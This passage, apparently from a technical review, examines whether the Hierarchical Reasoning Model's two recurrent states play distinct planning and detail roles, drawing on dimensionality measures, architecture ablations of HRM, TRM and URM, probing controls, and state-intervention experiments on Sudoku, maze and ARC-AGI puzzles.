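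This doesn't undermine the finding that z_H has the higher dimensionality. A shortage of independent inputs lowers both values and lowers the larger one more, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one. But the resemblance to mouse cortex carries little weight, because the HRM ratio is already about a third larger and would probably change with a different number of puzzles. Applying Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator, which is much less sensitive to sample size, to HRM would be a straightforward improvement.

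*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of Transformers, explains that noise spread evenly over all directions can also bias the participation ratio upward. Suppose a state has three strong directions, each with a variance of 100, and 500 faint ones, each with a variance of 1. Its participation ratio is 800² / 30,500, or about 21, although three directions carry nearly all the signal. A trained HRM adds no random noise of its own when it runs, but faint variation that no later step uses would raise the ratio in the same way.

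### Is there a replication on other tasks?

The closest work to a replication is by Rodrigues and Kang, who measured how the variance of z_H is distributed but did not compute participation ratios. They averaged z_H over all grid cells at each segment. The two directions of greatest variance accounted for 57% of the total across 200 Sudokus and 88.3% across 300 mazes. For the mazes, the first direction alone accounted for 70.6%.

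These percentages limit the participation ratio to at most about 6.2 for Sudoku, where two directions hold 57% of the variance, and about 1.9 for the mazes. The Sudoku limit is far below 89.95, even though the state and the task are nominally the same. Part of the difference may be because Rodrigues and Kang used the released version of HRM, which Wang and colleagues had trained on far fewer original puzzles.

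Averaging over the cells probably matters more. Every solved Sudoku contains each digit nine times, so if z_H held the same code for a given digit wherever it appeared, its average over the cells would be identical for every solved puzzle. Consistent with this, Rodrigues and Kang found that solved puzzles ended in a compact cluster, while failed ones stayed scattered. The low value therefore fits the explanation that z_H varies so much because it stores answers, but can't confirm it, because averaging also removes every other difference between cells.

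Rodrigues and Kang gave no matching figures for z_L, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the gap between the two states exists on mazes. Testing the Tiny Recursive Model would also be informative, because its two states share a module.

### Dimension and content

Even a well-measured gap in participation ratio would be weak evidence of what the states hold. If a state held a different list of random numbers for each puzzle, its participation ratio would be very high, though it would contain nothing useful. In the maze solver from the beginning of this report, a slow state that encoded only the choice between the northern and southern routes would vary in a single dimension, while a fast state that encoded corridors and dead ends might vary in dozens. A planner could therefore have the *lower* value. Wang and colleagues expect the opposite because they associate high dimensionality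 with flexibility, which may be right for brain regions that serve many tasks, but their HRM was solving only Sudokus.

The participation ratio can also change when the computation does not. If we halve the first number in the state with variances of 4, 1 and 1, and double the weights that multiply it, the network gives the same answers. But the variances become 1, 1 and 1, which raises the participation ratio from 2 to 3. HRM rescales its activations after each layer, which limits changes of this kind, but the ratio still does not depend on the computation alone.

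Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They suggest testing causation by restricting the dimensionality of z_H, but warn that this could also disturb training and make the result hard to interpret. Researchers could avoid that problem by reducing z_H to its strongest directions after training and measuring how much the answers worsen. This would show how many of the 90 or so dimensions the network uses, but not whether it uses them for a plan or for the answer.

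## Does performance depend on having two levels?

HRM's two states could differ in dimension or in content even if the model doesn't need both. Researchers have tested the need for two levels with architecture ablations, retraining the network without one level or with the two merged. The results depend on what they hold constant, because changing the levels often also changes the number of weights, the amount of computation or the path of the gradient. HRM's high level also consists of a module and a state, and a designer can remove one and keep the other.

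### Replacing both levels with one Transformer

ARC Prize ran the first of these tests in August 2025 on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of about the same size and kept the rest of the training pipeline. The Transformer still ran inside the outer loop, so it was recurrent but had no levels. It scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.

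With a single segment, HRM and the Transformer did equally well. With more segments, HRM did better, but its advantage shrank as the number of segments rose further. HRM does more computation per segment than the Transformer, and ARC Prize notes that this may explain part of the difference.

The number of segments had a much larger effect. Allowing two segments in training instead of one raised HRM's score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from the network learning to improve its own drafts during training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

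However, ARC-AGI may be a poor test of a planning level. When HRM answers, it receives the new grid and a code for the task, but not the task's example pairs, so it has to learn during training what each code stands for. When ARC Prize trained HRM on examples from the 400 evaluation tasks alone, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% originally. ARC Prize concludes that most of the performance comes from memorising solutions to the specific tasks in the evaluation. Even a network that had a planning level might therefore gain little from it on this test.

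Sudoku depends less on memorised rules. Ge, Liao and Poggio used it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* to test the reduced HRM, which has one eight-layer module and no z_H. It matched or slightly outperformed the original, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They show this in a training curve and give no table of scores, so small differences are uncertain. But the reduced network did less computation than HRM, so extra computation can't explain its performance. The single-state Transformer that Rodrigues and Kang trained on Sudoku also matched HRM, as described earlier.

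### One network, two states

These experiments removed the second module and the second state together. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) makes it possible to consider them separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau kept both states but updated them with a single two-layer network, *f*:

z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + *x*), six times

z_H ← f(z_H + z_L), once

Each segment has three of these cycles, so the network runs 21 times per segment. The puzzle *x* appears only in the first rule, and its presence or absence is enough to distinguish the two jobs. During training, the gradient runs back through all seven updates of the last cycle, whereas in HRM it covers only the last two updates.

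Jolicoeur-Martineau tested several versions on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing.

| Version | States | Networks | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 2 | 1 | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 7 | 1 | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortened gradient | 2 | 1 | 56.5% |
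| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |

Giving each state its own network lowered the score by 5 points, so the second module was unnecessary and possibly harmful. Merging the two states lowered it by 15.5 points, although the network still ran 21 times per segment. The table therefore favours keeping two states but updating both with one network. It also shows that most of TRM's lead over HRM has little to do with levels, since backpropagating through fewer steps is enough to remove nearly all of it.

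In the comparison of modules, the version with separate networks had 10 million weights instead of 5 million. With so few training puzzles, extra weights encourage overfitting. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers, which also doubled the weights, lowered the score to 79.5%. The version with separate networks may therefore have scored lower because it had more weights.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with equal numbers of weights. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules repeatedly update a grid. On an arithmetic task, they did almost equally well. Separate modules no longer did worse on Sudoku, which fits the idea that size was the problem, although Shakhvalieva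 and colleagues also used many more training puzzles. They conclude that an explicit hierarchy is unnecessary. But their own model still keeps both z_H and z_L and updates them in nested cycles, so their results show only that a second module is unnecessary.

A difference of 5 points between single runs could also easily come from the random seed or the choice of checkpoint. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice on Sudoku-Extreme, the best checkpoints scored 88.4% and 88.1%, but the final weights scored 70.0% and 84.6%. The loss from merging the states is less likely to be due to chance, because Glass and colleagues found it too. With final weights, their plain single-state network averaged 55.0% and TRM averaged 77.3%.

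### More states and more levels

If two states are better than one, a third level might help further. TRM's seven-state version doesn't really test this idea, though it seems to suggest otherwise. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave each of the six low-level updates its own state, which added storage but not another level. As Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, none of these states is a slower one that gathers the results of repeated fast updates.

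Neri and colleagues did add a level. They put an intermediate state, which can be called z_M, between z_L and z_H. In their version of TRM, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The network updates z_L twice, then updates z_M from z_L.
2. It repeats step 1.
3. It updates z_H from z_M.

The number of weights and the 21 network calls per segment stayed the same. On ARC-AGI-1, the ordinary TRM predicted 59.9% of the output symbols correctly and the three-level version 58.6%. For HRM, the result depended on the random seed. The two-level and three-level versions scored 60.6% and 60.3% with one seed, and 58.1% and 42.4% with another.

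These experiments used a single GPU and far less training than the original models received. Neither version of TRM solved any of the 419 test grids on its first two attempts. Models that can hardly solve a puzzle provide little evidence about whether a third level would help, so Neri and colleagues treat the question as open.

### One state with many speeds

A later design challenges the result in favour of two states. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass and colleagues carry a single state *s* and update it with a single rule:

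*s* ← (1 − *a*) ⊙ *s* + *a* ⊙ f(norm(*s*) + *x*)

Here "norm" rescales the state to a standard size, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The state holds 512 numbers, called channels, for each cell. The list *a* contains a fixed rate for each channel, which is the fraction of the way the channel moves towards the network's latest output. Yamashita and Tani used the same kind of averaging to make some of their robot's neurons slow, with 1/*a* as the time constant.

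The rates run from 1 to 1/49, each smaller than the last by the same factor. A channel with rate 1 replaces its contents at every call. Over the 21 calls of a segment, a channel with rate 1/7 keeps about 4% of its original value, and a channel with rate 1/49 keeps about 65%. The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels, those with rates of 1/7 or less, so the fast channels can affect the answer only through later updates to the slow ones. During training, Glass and colleagues vary the rates at random from puzzle to puzzle so that the network can't depend on exact timing.

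They compared this design with TRM using the same data, number of weights and number of network calls, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each model. On Sudoku-Extreme, the single-state model averaged 92.1% at its best checkpoints, 3.8 points above TRM. With the final weights, the lead grew to 13.9 points because TRM deteriorated late in training. On a set of six kinds of pencil puzzle, the single-state model led by 8.4 points at its best, though they trained TRM only once on this set. On mazes the two were about equal, at 94.2% and 94.5%.

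A model with one state can therefore outperform a model with two, but it is less clear whether it does so without a hierarchy. Parts of its state change at different speeds, and the answer is read from the slow part. These two features also distinguish z_H from z_L. Glass and colleagues describe the readout as reproducing TRM's two-state split inside a single state. Their ablations show how much each feature contributes. The scores below are for the final weights, averaged over two runs.

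| Version of the single-state model | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Output layer reads all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| Every channel has the rate 1/7 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging (every rate is 1) | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Averaging all channels at the same speed recovers about 27 of the 36 points that separate the plain network from the full design. Most of the benefit therefore comes from slowing the state down, which doesn't require separate fast and slow parts or a hierarchy. The other nine points depend on differences between channels. About five come from giving the channels a range of speeds, and four from reading only the slow ones. The effect of the readout is uncertain because the two runs that read all channels differed by about seven points, scoring 83.4% and 90.5%.

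The design therefore removes the second vector and the nested loops but rebuilds part of the hierarchy within one vector, whose channels have a gradual range of speeds instead of two distinct levels. Glass and colleagues suggest that the fast channels act as working memory while the slow ones assemble the answer. Their evidence is the accuracy of the different versions. They did not probe the channels or intervene on them, so they did not show whether the two groups hold different information.

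### Why a second state might help

Jolicoeur-Martineau explains TRM's two states by arguing that the network needs to keep both its current answer and the reasoning behind it, and that with only one state, the answer takes up space the reasoning could use. A simple shortage of space is an unlikely explanation, however, because the single-state design of Glass and colleagues performs better than TRM with 512 numbers per cell instead of 1,024. Storage may still matter in other designs. Glass and colleagues cite Grigory Sapunov's finding that a looped network with a single Transformer block failed on Sudoku-Extreme unless it had extra memory positions.

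Glass and colleagues also discuss the Simple Recursive Model of Liao and Poggio, who conjecture that z_H helps by giving the network access to earlier steps. Liao and Poggio replaced z_H with a connection that computes a summary once per segment and adds it to every update of a single state. They tried the model only on Sudoku, and there is no exact score, but Glass and colleagues think it does about as well as TRM, judging by its learning curve.

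Glass and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging to regularisation. Without averaging, their network solved nearly all the training puzzles but only 55% of the test puzzles. With averaging, it fitted the training puzzles less closely and did far better on new ones, as we would expect if a slow state limits overfitting. But slow channels preserve traces of earlier outputs, so the result is also compatible with Liao and Poggio's conjecture.

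### Results beyond Sudoku

The Universal Reasoning Model (URM), presented in *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), also uses only one state. According to Neri and colleagues, who worked from the official code, it updates that state repeatedly with one shared stack of layers. Its published score on ARC-AGI-1 is 53.8% with one attempt per task, while TRM and HRM scored 44.6% and 40.3% with two attempts. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that the URM study attributes much of the gain to this repeated use of the same layers and to nonlinear computation. But Glass and colleagues note that URM has twice as many blocks as TRM and trained for twice as many epochs, so its lead doesn't show that one state is better than two.

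Neri and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving URM a second, slower state and reading the answer from it. Both versions had the same number of weights and ran the shared layers 12 times per segment. After 120 epochs, the one-state version predicted 62.79% of symbols correctly and the two-state version predicted 62.80%. But neither version solved any test grid on its first two attempts, and neither did the team's other models.

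Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared HRM, TRM and URM in one pipeline, with matched data and evaluation but each model's own training recipe. TRM scored higher than URM on Sudoku (87.4% against 77.6%), while URM scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts (53.3% against 44.6%) and on the Game of Life (55.4% against 7.1%). We can't attribute these differences to having one state or two, because the training also differed and the papers disagree about URM's design. Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe it as having two timescales, which conflicts with Neri and colleagues' account. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also say they retrained the older models, but several scores match the published ones to a tenth of a point, so it is unclear how many come from new runs.

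The strongest result in favour of levels comes from language modelling. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) adapted HRM to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in web text. Han compared it with a Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly and has no levels. Each model had about 1.2 billion weights. Both were scored on the same kind of loss as in HRM's training, averaged over tokens and measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), where lower is better. The two-speed model reached 4.18, while the flat model never got much below 7.6 in five runs with different settings. A loss of 4.18 is equivalent to choosing among about 65 equally likely tokens, and 7.6 to choosing among about 2,000.

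Han attributes this gap to the hierarchy, but other features of the two-speed model could explain it. Han describes the model as a Universal Transformer with four additions: the two speeds, gates that control how much of a state each update replaces, a fixed starting state and a limit on how far back the gradient runs. The gates blend old and new activations, much like the averaging in Glass and colleagues' model, which scored 36 points lower on Sudoku without that averaging. Unless Han's flat model had similar gates, the gates could account for much of the gap.

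The flat model's loss is also so high that it may have failed to train properly. An ordinary Transformer, which has neither shared weights nor fast and slow parts, did about as well as the two-speed model. With identical settings, the Transformer had a slightly lower loss, 4.70 against 4.90. After Han tuned each model separately, the two-speed model had the lower loss, 4.31 against 4.54, in a comparison that used a single random seed. At most, Han's result shows that a network that reuses its weights benefits from some additional structure.

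### What accuracy leaves open

If removing a level lowers the score, the level may have helped only with training, as with the hierarchical agents described earlier. It could have done so through regularisation or by changing the path of the gradient. Neri and colleagues trained two versions of their three-level HRM that performed exactly the same updates in the same order. The gradient ran back through the last three updates in one version and the last seven in the other. With the same random seed, the first predicted 40.7% of symbols correctly and the second 60.3%. Removing a level usually changes the gradient's path too, and that change alone could produce a large difference in accuracy.

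Equal scores can be just as misleading. Shakhvalieva and colleagues devised an arithmetic task in which a network receives an expression with its operators hidden, along with the expression's value, and has to fill in the operators. They trained the same network eight times with the same random seed, changing only how far back the gradient ran. Two of the resulting networks solved 99.5% and 99.3% of new problems with values in the training range, 0 to 101. On problems with values from 102 to 201, the first solved 7.9% and the second 65.5%. The two had evidently learned different ways of solving the problems, although their scores in the training range were nearly the same.

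Networks with different numbers of states can reach the same score in different ways. A single-state network that matches HRM's score may not separate plan from detail, or it may have learned to separate them within its single state. An architecture ablation can't distinguish these cases because it compares only the scores of separately trained networks.

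## What can be read from each state with a probe?

To find out what a state contains, researchers can train a probe on it, or pass it through the network's output layer and read the resulting answer.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether the maze solver's slow state records which cells are on the route. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many mazes and save the slow state at a chosen point in each run. This gives a list of 512 numbers, *h*, for every cell.
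2. Label each cell 1 if it is on the shortest route and 0 if it is not.
3. Using most of the mazes, fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* tends to be positive for cells labelled 1 and negative for the others. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
4. Apply the fitted rule to the remaining mazes and count how many cells it classifies correctly.

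The test should use whole mazes that were left out of the probe's training data. Cells from the same maze have a lot in common, so a probe trained on some of them may do well on the rest without having learned anything that applies to other mazes.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the state's values, so its success means that the variable is present in a simple form. A probe with layers of its own can find variables stored in more complex forms, but it may also compute the variable itself. If a state held only a copy of the maze, a powerful enough probe could learn to solve the maze from it. As Hewitt and Liang (2019) warn in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a state that has lost no information about the input.

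### What a score has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little until we compare it with the accuracy it could reach for uninteresting reasons. The simplest comparison is the majority-class rate. If 92% of the network's paths are valid, a rule that always answers "valid" is right 92% of the time without using the state.

For another comparison, researchers can train the same probe on the input alone. The input includes the positions of the walls, so a probe could score perfectly on walls even if the network had worked out nothing. Researchers can also probe an untrained copy of the network, because random weights sometimes mix the input in ways that make a variable easier to read. If the probe does as well on this copy, training didn't produce the result. Wang and colleagues used an untrained HRM as a control for dimensionality but did not probe it for content.

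Hewitt and Liang added a test of the probe itself, which they call a control task. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. ELMo cannot have learned these labels. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated:

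selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high control score means it could have got most of its real-task score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

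Comparing two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

In a grid puzzle, a cell's position could provide a similar shortcut. If routes pass through the middle of a maze more often than through its corners, a probe can do fairly well just by identifying the cell. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in language models, using probes that predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of thought will succeed. One control gives all the states at a position the same random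 label. Another keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, so they had picked up something besides position. An experimenter could apply the same control to mazes by shuffling each cell's labels among the mazes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because random labels make an unnatural task, for which the best model is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a state can't contain information that helps with random labels. This matters for HRM because z_L receives the puzzle at every update and z_H never does. A control task based on the puzzle's symbols would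 probably be easier to solve from z_L, which would lower its selectivity without showing that z_L held less information about the solution.

Description-length probing replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states. The experimenter trains the probe on a few labels, uses it to predict the next batch, and counts −log₂ *p* bits for each label, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the correct one. The experimenter then trains the probe on the larger set and repeats the process. A label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9. The number of bits per label falls after a few batches if the variable is easy to read, but much later if the probe has to memorise it.

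### Decoding through the output layer

HRM's output layer multiplies each cell's state by a fixed set of weights to give a score for every possible symbol. Researchers can apply this layer to a state partway through a run and see which grid it produces. This needs no labels or further training, so there is no probe that could memorise anything.

The method assumes that the state encodes digits the way z_H does at the end of a segment, because the output layer was trained on that state. If z_L held the same digits in a different code, with the pattern for 1 standing for 2 and so on, the decoded grid would be wrong even though a newly trained probe could read every digit. For a Sudoku, the output layer also reads only about ten of the 512 directions in each cell's state, one per symbol, so it misses anything stored in the others. Similarly, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*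 (2026) reports that in language models that repeat their layers, how interpretable the states look depends heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate steps by running the high-level module once more before the output layer:

decoded grid = f_O(f_H(z_H, z_L))

Here f_O is the output layer. On a maze, the decoded grids seemed to show several possible paths at once. The network then seemed to drop blocked or inefficient paths until it reached a rough solution, and then refine that solution. On a Sudoku, it seemed to try out digits and backtrack from dead ends. On an ARC puzzle, it made small changes that steadily improved the grid.

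These are impressions from example runs, and Wang and colleagues say that a definitive account of HRM's algorithm is beyond the scope of their paper. The formula also uses both states and passes them through a four-layer module again. Each grid therefore shows the answer HRM would give if it updated z_H at that moment, and we can't tell which state the information came from. Half of the grids come from the middle of a cycle, when f_H would not normally run.

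Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded the two states separately for one hard Sudoku. The grid from z_H matched the solution, but the one from z_L broke the rules of Sudoku everywhere, with one row beginning 3, 3, 3. She concludes that z_L doesn't correspond to a solution, although f_H can turn it into one.

However, the grid from z_L has some relation to the solution. About 60 of its cells contain a digit, and about 24 of those digits are correct. If the digits were unrelated to the solution, about seven would match. This is only one puzzle, but in this example z_L evidently held part of the answer in a form that the output layer could partly decode.

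### An answer and a scratchpad

The example supports Jolicoeur-Martineau's view that z_H is the current answer and z_L the working behind it. On this reading, the two states don't represent different levels of abstraction, because a filled-in Sudoku grid is as detailed as its working. A planning state would have to hold something coarser than the answer, such as which part of the grid to work on next.

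*Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) explains why training would produce this arrangement. Training rewards z_H directly for a valid answer but shapes z_L only through its effect on z_H, so z_L is free to serve as a scratchpad.

They also use decoding to measure what a round of updates contributes. They decode z_H before and after the round, divide each symbol's probability after the round by its probability before, and take the logarithm. If the correct digit rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its value is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If another digit falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its value is log 0.6, or about −0.51. The round has helped if the correct digit's value is above the average for all the candidates. They can therefore measure the scratchpad's effect on the answer without knowing how to read the scratchpad itself.

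The answer-and-scratchpad reading explains the decoded grids more simply than planning does. But training almost guarantees that z_H will decode to an answer, so decoding one doesn't show that z_H holds nothing else. The state also carries information for the halting decision, and it could encode a plan in directions that don't affect the output layer's result.

### Probe scores for HRM's two states

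Rodrigues and Kang ran the most thorough set of probes on HRM, in September 2026. For Sudoku, they trained linear probes on 32,400 cells and tested them on 8,100, the equivalent of 400 and 100 grids. For properties of a whole maze, they trained on 800 mazes and tested on 200 others. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. The table shows some of the average scores, as percentages, after the first and last of the 16 segments.

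| Variable | z_H, first | z_H, last | z_L, first | z_L, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: digit breaks the row rule | 74.1 | 88.3 | 71.4 | 88.2 |
| Sudoku: digit breaks the column rule | 74.1 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 87.6 |
| Sudoku: digit breaks the box rule | 74.0 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Sudoku: digit is correct | 71.3 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 83.3 |
| Sudoku: digit in the cell | 98.5 | 98.9 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
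| Maze: path is valid | 84.6 | 95.7 | 68.3 | 92.1 |
| Maze: whole answer is correct | 85.7 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2: colour in the input | 91.5 | 81.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2: cell is on an object's edge | 85.0 | 82.0 | 98.2 | 97.6 |

For the three Sudoku rules, the final scores from z_H and z_L differ by at most 0.4 points, which is less than the typical variation between seeds. By this test, the two states hold nearly the same information about whether the current answer breaks the rules. The three results are not independent confirmations, because the directions the three probes found in z_H have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.035 for random directions. The probes seem to be reading one general sign that a cell conflicts with its neighbours.

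Rodrigues and Kang do not report majority-class rates, but some can be estimated from their other results. HRM filled in 81.8% of Sudoku cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would score about 82%. The probes for correctness scored hardly any better, at 82.5% and 83.3%. HRM's final path was valid in 92.4% of mazes, so the z_L probe's 92.1% is no better than always answering "valid", while the z_H probe is about three points better than that. The released HRM's published score on mazes is 74.5%, which suggests that always answering "correct" would score about the same. The probes for a fully correct answer scored only 77.5% and 75.8%.

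The rate for rule violations is harder to estimate. When cells in a row share a digit, at most one of them can be correct, so at least half are wrong. About 18% of all cells are wrong, so at most 36% can break the row rule, and always answering "no violation" would be right at least 64% of the time. Its true accuracy could be much higher, so it is unclear how impressive 88% is.

Rodrigues and Kang say that variables which depend on the solution become more accessible as HRM runs, but HRM's answers also improve, which changes the score a constant guess would get. After the first segment, only 24.7% of its maze paths were valid, so always answering "invalid" would have been right 75.3% of the time. The z_H probe made about 38% fewer errors than that guess. After the last segment, it made about 43% fewer errors than always answering "valid". Most of the z_H probe's rise in accuracy from 84.6%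 to 95.7% therefore reflects the changing mix of valid and invalid paths. The z_L probe started out worse than a constant guess and ended level with one.

These results don't prove that z_L lacks information about whether a path is valid. Only about 15 of the 200 test mazes would have had an invalid path, and the gap between the two states' scores is about seven mazes. With so few invalid paths, accuracy is a crude measure. A better one is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid path higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A constant guess gets 0.5 on this measure, however rare invalid paths are.

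Other probes show clearer differences between the states. On ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, probes can read the input colours and the edges of objects almost perfectly from z_L, but not from z_H. On Sudoku, they read the digit in each cell better from z_H. Rodrigues and Kang describe this digit both as a property of the input and as the one "currently encoded" in the cell. If it is the network's provisional answer, a high score from z_H is almost guaranteed, because the output layer is itself a linear readout of z_H. These differences are consistent with z_H holding an answer and z_L serving as a scratchpad that retains details of the puzzle. They give no sign that z_H holds a more abstract plan.

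Rodrigues and Kang also tried probes with two hidden layers. On Sudoku, these gained less than one point on average, so a linear probe could already read nearly all the information they found. On mazes, they report gains of up to 17.4 points from z_L at the last segment, mainly for whether the path connects the start to the goal. The linear probe had already scored 92.3% on this, which leaves room for only 7.7 more points, so the reported gain can't be measured from that score. They may have used a different linear baseline, which makes the size of the gain uncertain.

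### Why similar scores don't rule out separate roles

HRM computes each state from the other. If a route were computed in z_H and then copied into z_L as context for the next moves, probes would find it in both states. By the end of the first segment, the states have exchanged information several times, so probes trained on states from the ends of segments can't show where a piece of information first appeared. Recording the states after every update would be more informative.

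Two probes with the same accuracy may also make different mistakes. Suppose each is right for 88% of cells. If a third probe that reads both states together also scores 88%, the states probably hold the same information. If it scores 97%, each state must hold information the other lacks. Rodrigues and Kang report scores only for the separate states.

Unequal scores wouldn't show that the two states do different jobs, either. The puzzle enters through z_L, so that state would hold more detail about the input even if it had no distinct role. One state may also store a variable in a form that a linear probe reads more easily, or make it easier for the probe to memorise, as ELMo's first layer apparently did.

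A network also doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode properties their task doesn't require. The earlier experiment that deleted probe directions suggests that HRM may do the same.

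## What happens when a whole state is removed, frozen or replaced?

When researchers change a state in a running network, the result depends heavily on what they put in its place.

### Ways to change a state

Suppose the maze solver is partway through a maze, and an experimenter wants to know what its slow state contributes. The experimenter can:

- Set the state to zero, to see whether the network can do without it.
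- Set it to its average over many mazes. This removes what is specific to the current maze but keeps what all mazes have in common.
- Replace it with the state from a randomly chosen maze and average the damage over many choices. This also removes what is specific to the maze, but uses values that the network really produces.
- Freeze it at its current value, to see whether later updates to it matter.
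- Move it in time, by inserting the value it had earlier in the same run or would have had later. This shows whether the state improves as the run goes on.
- Insert the state from a particular "donor" maze and check whether the answer shifts towards the donor's answer.

Zeroing a state takes information away. A donor state also supplies false information, so it can do much more harm.

Rodrigues and Kang zeroed, froze, moved and transplanted HRM's states. They number the 16 segments from 0 to 15. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to or subtracted from the share of Sudoku cells filled correctly and the share of mazes with a valid path. Without intervention, these shares were 78% to 82% for Sudoku and 92% to 94% for mazes, depending on the set of puzzles.

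| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Maze, z_H | Maze, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in segment 15 only | −26.0 | at most 1.0 lost | −38.5 | at most 4.5 lost |
| Freeze from segment 4 on | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Donor state in segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor state in segment 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | 43 to 56 lost |

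### On Sudoku, the solution is in z_H

Zeroing z_H in a single segment lowered the score by 6.8 points in segment 0, 13.0 in segment 12 and 26.0 in segment 15. Zeroing z_L in any one segment lowered it by at most one point. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_H holds the developing solution and that z_L is a temporary working state.

Freezing z_H near the start of a run lowered the score by 9.1 points, and freezing it later caused a smaller drop. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the output layer computes the answer from z_H, so a network with a frozen z_H can do little more than repeat an early answer. The drop therefore mostly shows how much that answer would have improved. Freezing z_L is more informative because the network can still update z_H. It had almost no effect, so z_H can keep improving even when z_L is out of date.

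Moving z_H to a different segment changed accuracy only slightly. Inserting a later z_H, from segment 9, 12 or 15, into segment 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Inserting an earlier z_H, from segment 10, into segments 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. These small effects are in the direction we would expect if z_H improves steadily.

The donor experiment, which used 250 pairs of puzzles, gives the best evidence. Replacing one puzzle's z_H in segment 15 with that of another puzzle, the donor, reduced accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11.1%, so 11.6% is roughly what HRM would score if it returned the donor's solution.

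After a transplant in segment 4, final accuracy was only 17.7%, although the network had eleven more segments and received the correct clues at every z_L update. In the puzzle that Rodrigues and Kang display, 23 of the 81 cells are clues, so copying the clues and getting everything else wrong would score 28%. HRM must have overwritten some of the clues, and it does so in their example.

HRM recovers much better from an empty z_H than from a wrong one. Zeroing z_H in segment 15 left accuracy at 55.8%. This is plausibly because a donor z_H already contains a nearly finished solution, which HRM tends to leave unchanged. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* describes a related problem in ordinary runs, where wrong states called spurious attractors can draw the network away from the solution.

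These results show that z_H holds an answer the network relies on, but not that it holds a plan, since storing only a filled-in grid in z_H would produce the same effects.

### On mazes, the two tests disagree

In the maze experiments, the share of correct cells is a poor measure. Most cells are walls or floor that HRM can copy from the input, so zeroing either state throughout changed this share by less than one point. The share of valid paths fell by 32.5 points when z_H was zeroed and by 8.5 points when z_L was zeroed. Judging by these figures, z_H matters more than z_L.

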